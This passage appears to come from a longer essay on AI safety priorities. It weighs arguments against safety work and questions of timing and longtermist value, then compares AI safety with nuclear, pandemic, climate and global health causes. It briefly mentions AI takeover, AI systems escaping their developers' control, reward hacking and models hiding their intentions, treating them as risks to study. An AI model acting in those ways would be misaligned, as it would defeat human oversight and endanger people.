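1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss an argument that people should not provide safety measures. In this argument, a "failure" is an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising a scalpel doesn't help it become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle, and want defenders of safety work to explain which premise they reject.

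Optimists reject premise 1 because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, because it takes more and more precision, while causing damage takes none. And even if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse is worse when the systems are more powerful. These are reasons to expect some failure eventually, but they don't make it certain. For example, if people stopped building more powerful systems once they had what they needed, safety would not have to keep up with danger that grows without limit.

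A defender could instead reject premise 2 by proposing *mitigation*, which limits the damage when something fails, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this often helps, but warn that it could make the timing of failures more variable. Suppose the damage from a failure grows with the square of the years before it happens. A failure after exactly ten years does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after five years or fifteen, the average time is the same but the expected damage is 125. They also concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab as she fell.

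The most promising replies consider what happens after the first failure. One is that a serious failure teaches people more than a slight one, and another is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to each later rise in AI capability, and that AI's benefits are too uncertain to justify the risk. They have more trouble with a third reply, which they illustrate with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first explosion will then be the larger one, in the town. They say the cases differ because an AI Armageddon isn't certain, and because losing the village might lead people to protect the town. But they agree that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated.

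This reply seems to identify the main weakness in the argument. The early fall protects the climber because she stops climbing once her bones are broken. If an early AI disaster killed 10,000 people and ended the development of dangerous AI for good, while a later one would kill all 8 billion, safety work would have to cut the chance of the later disaster below 1 in 800,000 to reduce expected deaths. But if companies kept developing dangerous AI after the early disaster, withholding safety measures would add 10,000 deaths and leave the later danger in place. The companies responded to the incidents of 2026 by changing their practices and releasing more capable models, though this is weak evidence about what would happen after a real disaster, since the incidents killed nobody.

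The argument is more convincing against some kinds of safety work than others. A patch that stops small, embarrassing failures but leaves the tendency behind them in place removes a warning and lets the company go on to a more powerful system. A test that reveals the tendency gives people the warning without the disaster. Research that corrects the tendency could prevent the disaster, provided it still works on stronger systems.

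### Safety research that speeds up AI

Safety work can also bring dangerous AI closer. Cappelen and colleagues quote Hendrycks's remark that "safety and general capabilities are hard to disentangle". For instance, a detector for reward hacking may help a company train agents that actually do the work they are given, which would make the agents both safer and more valuable. Cappelen and colleagues add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which could lead to an earlier catastrophe.

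The harm from bringing the launch forward depends on how much an extra month of research would lower the risk. If the launch risk is 20 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, an extra month lowers it by about 0.17 percentage points. A technique that brings the launch forward by a month therefore has to lower the risk by more than that to be worthwhile. Most projects would move the date by less than a day, so a small benefit justifies them. The harm is more serious for a method that turns an unreliable model into a product companies can sell. Someone choosing between projects has a reason to prefer those that AI companies would not pay for anyway, such as tests of whether a model hides its intentions, because these are less likely to speed up AI and more likely to go undone.

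### Early work and late work

The value of a year's work also depends on which year it is. Ord gave one main reason to work late in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The distant future is hard to foresee, so someone who starts decades early may work on the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or something that others will later do more easily with better tools.

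He also gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it loses less by turning early.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who learns a skill at 20 can use it for longer than someone who learns it at 50.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people early on may produce a hundred hours of work later, because the recruits go on to recruit others.
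- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in order, as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next, and extra workers can't replace the missing years.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was less than a tenth as valuable in 2014 as it would be later, and that work on growth or direction was ten times as valuable then as it would be later. He therefore favoured building people and resources first and moving to technical research in later decades. He allowed for some early research, partly because a movement with nothing concrete to show would struggle to attract money or academic respect.

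This advice depended on the forecasts of the time. In one survey, experts gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the most prominent researchers gave the same chance by 2050. People who still expect it around 2050 can follow much of Ord's plan. For anyone who expects it in 2027 or 2028, the same reasoning now favours direct research, because the systems to study already exist and new recruits would hardly have time to learn the work.

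The constant-rate model of AI's arrival gives a rough idea of the risk that a slow project finishes too late. If the median arrival date is 24 years away, a five-year project has an 87 percent chance of finishing before AI arrives. If the median is three years away, the chance is 31 percent. A one-year project would then have a 79 percent chance, so the five-year project would need to do about two and a half times as much good to be the better choice. Some slow projects would do that much more good, such as founding an organisation that goes on to train hundreds of people.

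### What to leave to later AI

Another reason to wait is that AI may soon do some of the work itself. If a trustworthy superintelligence could solve a problem in an afternoon, people have little reason to spend ten years on it now. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies three kinds of problem that people shouldn't leave for AI to solve later.

Some problems arrive before advanced AI can help with them, such as a new weapon that appears early in an intelligence explosion. Others have solutions that are available only for a while, such as agreements to share power. A rule may also take years to pass through a slow institution, or an early decision may set a precedent that is hard to reverse. The last kind of work makes AI help arrive sooner, improves it or changes who can use it.

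Removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of AI in government belongs to this last kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the Covid pandemic of the delay such obstacles can cause. American regulators held a key meeting about emergency approval of the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they have to announce meetings at least 15 days in advance. Even if a superintelligent adviser gave regulators the right answer immediately, they could still have to wait for the meeting to act on it.

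By this test, people could postpone research into slowing human ageing, for example, since a later AI could probably do it faster and the opportunity would remain. But they couldn't leave the problem of making AI trustworthy to a later AI, because only a trustworthy AI could safely take over the job. AI systems that people don't fully trust could still do part of this research under supervision, which is a reason to work now on how to supervise them. The test can't rank the many problems that do need early attention, so someone with one career still has to choose among them. MacAskill and Moorhouse include problems as different as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space.

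### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

People who are unsure when AI will arrive have to decide which dates to plan for. Some advocates give early dates more attention than their probability alone would justify. They argue that if AI comes soon, only the few people who already have the right skills can do anything about it, so each of them matters more. They also argue that the danger would be greater, which leaves more risk to remove.

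Forethought uses *leverage* to mean the good someone can expect to do if AI arrives at a given time. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its researchers accept that an early date means fewer helpers and more danger, but say a later date gives people time to gather resources and understand the problem. They also think advocates of focusing on early dates overlook how good the future would be after an AI takeover is prevented, since preventing one achieves less if a dictator then takes control or a plague kills everyone.

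Two of the researchers therefore estimated how likely a future without an AI takeover was to turn out nearly as well as possible. For 2035, one of them gave an 80 percent chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, a 96 percent chance of then avoiding other catastrophes, a 65 percent chance that people with good enough values would have power, and a 55 percent chance of avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. Multiplying these gives about 27 percent.

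| AI research fully automated by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.043 |

(Forethought gives 0.14 for the first researcher in 2045, but the four factors it lists multiply to 0.16.) The two researchers disagree about how good the future is likely to be, but both think 2035 is the best of the three dates. They lower their 2027 figure mainly because sudden progress could let a tiny group seize power, and their 2045 figure mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then. The ranking is weak evidence, because they describe many of the inputs as guesses and admit that on another day they might have put 2027 first.

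On these figures, and leaving aside which date is more likely, someone working to prevent a takeover should plan for 2027 rather than 2035 if they could reduce the risk by at least 29 to 54 percent more in the earlier case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well meet this condition. If the safety field grew by 10 to 25 percent a year, as the effective altruism community has, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If each person's contribution shrank in proportion, a year of work would achieve two to six times as much in the earlier case. However, a researcher who has until 2035 has eight more years to work, which could cancel the advantage.

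Forethought argues that donors, by contrast, should plan for dates closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to grow and because money might later pay for large numbers of AI researchers working under supervision. It argues that people trying to improve the futures in which no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups, should plan for even later dates, since humanity is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

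An invented example combines probability with leverage. Suppose the chances of the three dates are 30, 40 and 30 percent. A researcher thinks she could reduce the risk of takeover by 3 units if AI research is automated by 2027, 1.5 units by 2035 and 1 unit by 2045. A donor's figures are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each probability by the reduction in risk and by the first researcher's value for the future gives these shares of the expected benefit:

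| AI research fully automated by | Probability | Researcher's share | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 47% | 21% |
| 2035 | 40% | 41% | 55% |
| 2045 | 30% | 12% | 24% |

The researcher and the donor agree about when AI will arrive, but the researcher should give an arrival in 2027 more attention than its probability suggests and the donor should give it less, though both should still consider other dates. Forethought notes that work aimed at an early arrival also builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI came later. A student who needs four more years of training can do almost nothing about an arrival in 2027, however likely it is, and should choose a course based on how useful it would be if AI came later.

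## How the value of the far future enters the calculation

The example of spending a million dollars on safety included only the 8 billion people alive today. Many advocates also count everyone who might live later, which makes *V*, the value at stake, far larger. Suppose a million dollars lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, a pessimistic figure. In expectation, this saves 80 people alive now. If another 100 trillion people would live in the future as long as humanity survives, it also preserves a million future lives in expectation.

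### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could exist if humanity spread to other stars. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, at about 10^13. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

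Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the future. If humanity's future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of it, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of extinction. By the same arithmetic, delaying advanced AI by ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point, provided that the delay creates no new dangers. Bostrom reached a different conclusion in his later case for launching within months or years because there he counted only people who already exist.

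The argument assumes that future lives would be good on average and that lives matter equally whenever they occur. If well-being counted for 1 percent less with each year of delay, a life a thousand years from now would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today, and the far future would hardly matter. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting because being born later doesn't seem to make anyone's pain or happiness less important.

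### The case for strong longtermism

*Strong longtermism* is the view that the far-future effects of our most important decisions matter more than their other effects. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend this view by comparing ways of spending $100. Saving a life with antimalarial bednets costs around $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. The billion dollars then lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. What this is worth depends on how many people the future would contain:

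- With 10^24 future people, their main estimate, $100 is worth a trillion lives.
- With 10^18, it is worth a million lives.
- With 10^14, it is worth 100 lives, still 4,000 times as many as the bednets save.

The smallest estimate is for a humanity that never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, with 10 billion people living in each century. The main estimate includes space settlement and conscious digital beings. Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 0.01 percent chance of humanity settling the whole Milky Way would add 10^32 to the expected number of future lives, so an unlikely scenario can determine that expected number.

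They acknowledge that no hard evidence supports their figures for AI safety. Their estimate of what a billion dollars achieves is as low as the pessimist's in the earlier example, and the field has grown a lot since 2021, so extra money may now achieve less. Their conclusion holds despite these doubts only because *V* is so large, which makes the size of the future the most important number in the argument.

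### Why high risk can make survival worth less

People who worry about existential risk often say that it is very high, which seems to make reducing it more valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, argues that this is often wrong. He begins with a simple model from Ord. Each century of human life is worth *v*, and each carries the same chance *r* of extinction from any cause. Somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. (These letters follow Thorstad, so *r* and *f* have new meanings here.)

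If humanity gets through this century, it secures this century's value *v*. It also has a 1 − *r* chance of getting through the next one, a (1 − *r*)² chance of getting through the one after that, and so on. The value of surviving this century is therefore

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* / *r*

Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Multiplying the two gives

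gain = *f* × *r* × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

The risk *r* cancels out because a higher risk means the same proportional cut removes more danger, but also makes humanity less likely to last long afterwards. Cutting a 20 percent risk to 18 percent gains 0.1*v*, and so does cutting a 2 percent risk to 1.8 percent. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when risk is high. It gains 0.05*v* if the risk starts at 20 percent and 0.5*v* if it starts at 2 percent.

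A permanent risk of 20 percent a century is inconsistent with the estimates of a vast future. At that rate, humanity can expect to complete only four more centuries, or 40 billion lives at 10 billion a century. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, 10^14 lives, is 2,500 times as large.

Thorstad shows that several obvious changes to the model don't add much to the value of reducing risk. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, the cut in risk from 20 to 18 percent gains 4.5*v*. Cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* future century would gain about 0.56*v*, and even a 90 percent cut in every century would gain only 45*v*.

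But 0.1*v*, a tenth of the value of a century of human life, is still a great deal. If we put Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending into Thorstad's model, a billion dollars gains 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is about twice as cost-effective as bednets, though the guess is too uncertain to establish a twofold advantage. Thorstad agrees that reducing existential risk may still be valuable. His result is a problem for people who rely on an enormous future to make up for weak evidence about what safety work achieves.

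### If the danger passes

Reducing risk this century is worth far more if risk is high now but soon falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations go through a *time of perils*, when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk this century and 0.01 percent in each century after that. The safe future is then worth about 10,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk to 18 percent raises the chance of reaching that future by two percentage points, which is worth about 200*v*. That is 2,000 times what the same cut is worth if risk stays at 20 percent in every later century.

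The gain is this large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low. The table gives the value, calculated with Thorstad's formula, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
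| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### Whether advanced AI would end the time of perils

People who think risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful. They therefore need a reason to expect risk to fall, and in the example it has to fall 2,000-fold. Thorstad examines three such reasons and finds none convincing.

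Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example more patient or united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population. A world government would represent at most 20 times as many people as one of these countries, so it would have at most 20 times as strong a reason to prevent extinction. This would help, but it is far from enough.

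The second reason is economic growth. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, rich people gain little from consuming more and have a lot to lose, so they spend more and more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the risks that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country has a reason to leave the spending to others.

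The third is space settlement, which would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But natural hazards are only a tiny part of the total risk in Ord's estimates. An AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but we probably won't have them for thousands of years.

Advanced AI could strengthen all three reasons by giving governments better advice, doing safety research quickly and making space travel easier. It could also speed up the invention of weapons, so it wouldn't necessarily lower the total risk.

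A single superintelligent AI, or a government that controlled one, might also reduce risk more directly, by preventing every war and catching every engineered disease before it spread. Greaves and MacAskill describe how an AI ruler could monitor all of society and stay in power for as long as civilisation lasts. This route is the most likely to bring risk close to 0.01 percent within a century. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote but sets it aside because it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. His argument therefore doesn't refute the version of the time of perils hypothesis that matters most for AI safety.

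That version still has serious problems. An AI able to stop every plague and war could also enforce a dictatorship forever, so removing most existential risks this way might cause another existential catastrophe. A world with several competing AI systems would be less vulnerable to this but might keep having arms races. If such a world had an existential risk of 1 percent a century, the cut from 20 to 18 percent would be worth only 2*v*. If Thorstad is right that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, there may be no AI powerful enough to protect everyone.

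However, the time of perils can matter even if we aren't confident in it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI brings the risk down to 0.01 percent after this century, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20 percent. The cut is then worth about 20*v*, nearly all of it from the 10 percent chance. That possibility would contribute less than the 0.1*v* from the case where the risk persists only if its probability were below about 1 in 2,000. Thorstad's doubts don't justify a probability that low.

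This argument is for surviving until AI can protect humanity, so it supports preventing a plague in the meantime as well as working on AI safety. Within AI safety, it supports making the first very powerful systems trustworthy and useful for defence, and placing limits on anyone who might use them to rule.

### Later events that erase today's influence

A second reason for doubt is that the effects of today's work might not last. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models this with "exogenous nullifying events". For example, people might prevent extinction this century, but a war might kill everyone in the year 20,000, leaving the world as empty from then on as if they had failed. Or humanity might die out, but another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation, after which the earlier failure no longer matters in the model. If such events happen at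 a steady rate *n* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*nt*), which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows.

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. For work on existential risk, he is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. He also assumes that a million dollars buys a proportional share of that increase, which comes to 2 in 100 trillion. This is half a million times smaller than the effect Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI.

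If humanity stays on Earth, reducing existential risk does more good than public health only if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 83 million years. This condition is very demanding, because another intelligent species might well evolve sooner. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, nullifying events need only be rarer than about one every 7,400 years. The threshold falls so far because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so each extra year of influence is worth more than the last.

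The result also depends heavily on the pessimistic assumption about how much spending lowers the risk. If a million dollars lowered it by 1 in 10 billion instead, and future people in the Solar System had 100 times as much total well-being as people do today, work on existential risk would be the better use of money even if humanity stayed on Earth and nullifying events happened every 170 years. Better evidence about what safety work achieves could therefore strengthen the longtermist case as much as any argument about space.

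Tarsney thinks that preventing extinction may do more long-run good than improving institutions, because later generations can't reverse extinction, but they can undo a reform of laws or values, or achieve it themselves if we fail.

AI complicates this conclusion. Tarsney's example measures success by whether an intelligent civilisation exists. An AI that killed everyone and then spread through space might count as one, although most people would call that a catastrophe. The long-term value of choosing an AI's goals depends on how long they would last. If they can be locked in, choosing them could have effects as durable as preventing extinction. If AI systems keep replacing one another and their goals change each time, a method that instils good goals in one generation may have no lasting effect beyond helping people survive that generation.

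### Acting on tiny probabilities

Tarsney finds that uncertainty strengthens the longtermist case. He gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars if it survives the next thousand years. If it does, he gives another 1 in 1,000 chance that nullifying events happen no more than once in a million years. Even with his pessimistic figure for what money achieves, these chances make work on existential risk at least 47 times as good as public health. If he adds small chances of very fast space travel and vast populations of simulated people, it becomes at least 160 billion times as good.

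Such figures make many people suspicious, including Tarsney. Most of the expected value might come from a combination of assumptions with a probability of around 10^−18. Philosophers use *fanaticism* to mean giving up a large and certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one.

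A rule against such gambles also has problems. Suppose a series of bets starts with a guaranteed prize, and each later bet offers a far larger prize than the one before at a very slightly lower chance of winning. Taking each step seems reasonable, but enough steps lead to the fanatical gamble. To avoid it, you have to refuse some step, even though that step barely lowers your chance of winning and can increase the prize by any amount. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that such refusals lead to other implausible choices. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible objections to their view, but tentatively conclude that it doesn't succeed.

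They also reply that the probabilities are not so small. If a billion dollars lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, spending it is more likely to save lives than wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, which nobody considers fanatical. This reply is weaker for an individual donor, because by the same estimate a $10,000 donation has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

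This reply applies to the chance that safety work succeeds, but not to the chance that the future is vast. The seat belt protects someone who certainly exists, while most of the 10^24 future people exist only in unlikely scenarios. A reader who wants to ignore tiny probabilities can leave out those scenarios and still count the danger to people alive now and in the next few centuries. That reader should favour work on AI dangers that are fairly likely and fairly near, such as systems that escape their developers' control, over research that would be useful only if humanity settles the galaxy.

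### Whether anyone can know if the effects are good

Almost any action has effects that nobody can foresee. If you delay a stranger by a few seconds, a different child may be born, and that child's descendants may include a tyrant or a great doctor. Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects like these cancel out in expectation, because the tyrant is no more likely to result from delaying the stranger than from leaving them alone. Safety research is different because people do it to make AI safer, and Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to insist that it is just as likely to make AI more dangerous.

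A harder objection is that we may be missing important considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and missed the value of helping science to develop. People today may be making as large a mistake. Greaves and MacAskill answer that reasonable decisions have to be based on the information people have, and that an unknown possibility is no reason to prefer one option over another until someone identifies it. This is true, but the medieval example is also a reason to trust detailed plans for the next million years less.

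Some philosophers go further and say that with so little evidence, nobody should have exact probabilities. A person might then consider a range of estimates reasonable, including some on which bednets do more good than AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill think the estimates that favour bednets are unreasonable. In one example they give, there are 10^14 future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and spending a billion dollars on AI safety removes only 0.001 percent of that chance. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than spending it on bednets.

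But all of the numbers in that example are based on the assumption that safety work helps at least a little, and critics have given specific reasons to think it might do harm, for example by speeding up AI or removing useful warnings. These possible harms don't cancel out the way the stranger's descendants do, because they are more likely if the work is done than if it isn't.

People who take this problem seriously should favour projects that are easier to judge as helpful or harmful. A test that reveals whether a model is hiding its intentions is likely to be useful under many assumptions, although it could still give false confidence. It is much harder to tell whether helping one country win the race for advanced AI would be good for people a thousand years from now.

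Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people who can't yet identify good long-term projects could fund research to find them or save their money for later. Both would help with cluelessness, but they work poorly if advanced AI arrives within a few years and settles many questions before anyone spends the savings.

### Survival or a better future

Most longtermist work on AI tries to make sure that humanity survives and stays in control. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that this neglects how good the future will be if humanity survives. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* calls the two aims Surviving and Flourishing and gives them roughly similar priority. It argues that Flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably harder to make progress on.

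To illustrate the claim about size, suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives achieve on average 10 percent of the best possible value. The expected value of the future is then 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, while doubling the average value of those futures would raise it to 16 percent.

The quality might be this low because, in MacAskill's view, the best future is probably a very narrow target (Brobin, 2026, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*). One of the "Better Futures" essays models the value of the future as a product of many factors, such as how people treat other kinds of minds and how they share resources. If there were 20 such factors and humanity did 80 percent as well as possible on each, the future would have only about 1 percent of the best possible value.

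*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reply, objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, because each factor lies between zero and one. It also argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10^−20 of the best possible value, which would make Flourishing overwhelmingly more important than survival. MacAskill doesn't conclude this. The example is a good reason to distrust the model, because the result depends so heavily on how many factors someone lists that it can't support a precise ranking.

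Defenders of putting survival first can reply that only people who survive can improve their world, as earlier generations did by ending legal slavery in most countries. This reply is strong when mistakes are reversible, but weaker if AI leads to lock-in, because a mistake made in the next few decades could then last as long as civilisation does. Thorstad's argument also applies to flourishing. He notes that uncertainty about how long the future will last should lower the value of other attempts to improve it, so if humanity faces a 20 percent risk in every century, a better constitution for the galaxy isn't worth much.

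The two aims call for different work on AI. For survival, the most useful projects keep AI under control and stop people from using it to make weapons. For Flourishing, it matters more who controls AI, whether anyone can challenge them, and whether conscious AI systems have any protection.

### When preventing suffering comes first

People who think that preventing terrible suffering matters more than creating happiness have less reason to value survival for its own sake, since a longer and larger future could contain more suffering. They can still use Thorstad's calculation to estimate how long the future might last, but if risk soon falls to 0.01 percent a century, a bad future would last longer, just as a good one would.

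Suppose extinction leads to no further suffering, an ordinary future contains one unit of it, and a future in which AI creates vast numbers of miserable digital workers contains 1,000 units. A project that shifts one percentage point of probability from extinction to an ordinary future adds 0.01 units of expected suffering. A project that shifts a tenth of a point from the worst future to an ordinary one removes about one unit, 100 times as much. Someone who cared only about suffering would reject the first project and choose the second. Few people hold that view, but the example shows how far priorities can differ.

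The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AI should be a priority for these people too, because some AI futures could contain enormous suffering. It recommends influencing the goals of AI systems and adding precautions that limit the damage if those goals turn out wrong. These people might therefore prefer research on preventing the worst outcomes to research that only makes human survival more likely.

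Greaves and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion. They argue that work on AI could be good even if the continuation of civilisation were bad on balance, because an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily leave an empty universe. The AI might settle other stars and create a huge workforce, which might be able to suffer. A plague that killed everyone would leave nobody to suffer or to cause suffering on that scale. People who mainly want to reduce suffering therefore have a much stronger reason to work on AI than on pandemics, whereas for people who mainly want humanity to survive, extinction from either cause is about equally bad.

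## AI safety compared with other causes

Someone can believe that advanced AI is coming soon, that it is dangerous and that safety work helps, and still have good reason to give to another cause. Premise 5 is that the next million dollars would do more good in AI safety than anywhere else. The size of each danger isn't enough to establish this, because extra money may do more good on a smaller problem that has received far less funding.

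### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons already exist, and a president could start a war with them at any time. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by then.

The ranking therefore depends on how much weight people give to extinction. Suppose a catastrophe short of extinction kills a fifth of humanity on average. On the superforecasters' figures, the expected loss is then about 0.86 percent of the population from nuclear war and 0.73 percent from AI, so the two risks are similar by this measure. Someone who accepts the same forecasts but cares mainly about extinction, because it would also prevent all later generations, should think AI is much the larger problem.

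An advocate of AI safety can reply that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and that if AI arrives within a few years, there is little time for a war to happen first. But Ord reports that funding for arms control has collapsed, so an extra dollar there may do an unusual amount of good. A donor who expects AI after 2050 and cares mostly about people alive today could reasonably choose to fund work on preventing nuclear war.

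### Pandemics

The best argument for biosecurity is that people already know what to build. Cleaner indoor air, better masks and early detection would help against a natural flu, a laboratory accident or a terrorist's virus. They would also prevent ordinary illness, so spending on them would do some good even if no catastrophe came. AI safety researchers have no comparable list of measures they would trust to control a superintelligence.

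Ord and the tournament's experts both thought AI was about three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to end humanity's prospects. On those figures, biosecurity is the better choice if a dollar spent on it removes more than three times as large a share of pandemic risk as a dollar spent on AI safety removes of AI risk. On the superforecasters' figures, it would have to remove 38 times as large a share. That ratio is weak evidence against biosecurity because it depends on the superforecasters' very low estimate for engineered pandemics, which they didn't debate.

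Better masks and vaccines wouldn't stop an AI, or a dictator who controlled one, from taking power by means other than a disease. People who think such a takeover is the main danger from AI have a reason to prioritise AI safety over biosecurity, even if biosecurity projects are more reliable.

### Climate change

Climate change is already harming people, and scientists understand its cause. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) pointed out that the statement didn't mention climate change, even though that catastrophe had very likely begun. It argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important.

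Advocates of AI safety mostly answer that the field is neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that far fewer people work on the most important challenges from AI than on climate change, so newcomers to climate work typically find more of the good projects already taken. The existential risk from climate change also seems small, and most of it is in later centuries.

This argument is about typical projects, so a cheap campaign that changed a large country's energy policy could still do more good than an average AI safety grant. Someone who thinks people won't build advanced AI this century would also put climate change first, since AI would then neither solve the problem nor make it irrelevant.

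### Global health and people alive now

Global health charities have much better evidence that they save lives than AI safety groups, which can't show that they have saved anyone. Researchers can give bednets to some villages and not to others, then compare the number of deaths. At about $4,000 per life saved, a billion dollars would save 250,000 people if charities could keep finding places that needed nets.

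An advocate can answer this by counting only the 8 billion people alive today, not trillions of future people, provided that the danger is near and the work reduces it. Suppose the years these people have left to live are spread evenly between 0 and 80, and a child saved by a bednet gains 60 years. A billion dollars of bednets then adds 15 million years of life. The table shows how much a billion dollars of safety work would need to reduce the chance of extinction to match this.

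| When the catastrophe would happen | Average years lost by each person alive today | Reduction needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 37 | 0.005 percentage points |
| In 24 years | 20 | 0.01 percentage points |
| In 60 years | 2.5 | 0.075 percentage points |

The bar is higher for later catastrophes because most people alive today will have died of something else within 60 years. If the argument doesn't count the astronomical number of possible future lives, it therefore needs a risk within decades, as well as evidence that safety work is effective. The pessimist described earlier, who thought a billion dollars would lower the risk by 0.001 points, should buy bednets in all three cases. The optimist, who thought it would lower the risk by one point, should fund AI safety in all three.

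### What governments should spend

Governments usually apply an easier test than donors do. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so a project can pass their test even if it costs 2,500 times as much to save a life as bednets do.

The economist Charles Jones applies this test to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in response. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

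Jones's main model has these inputs:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
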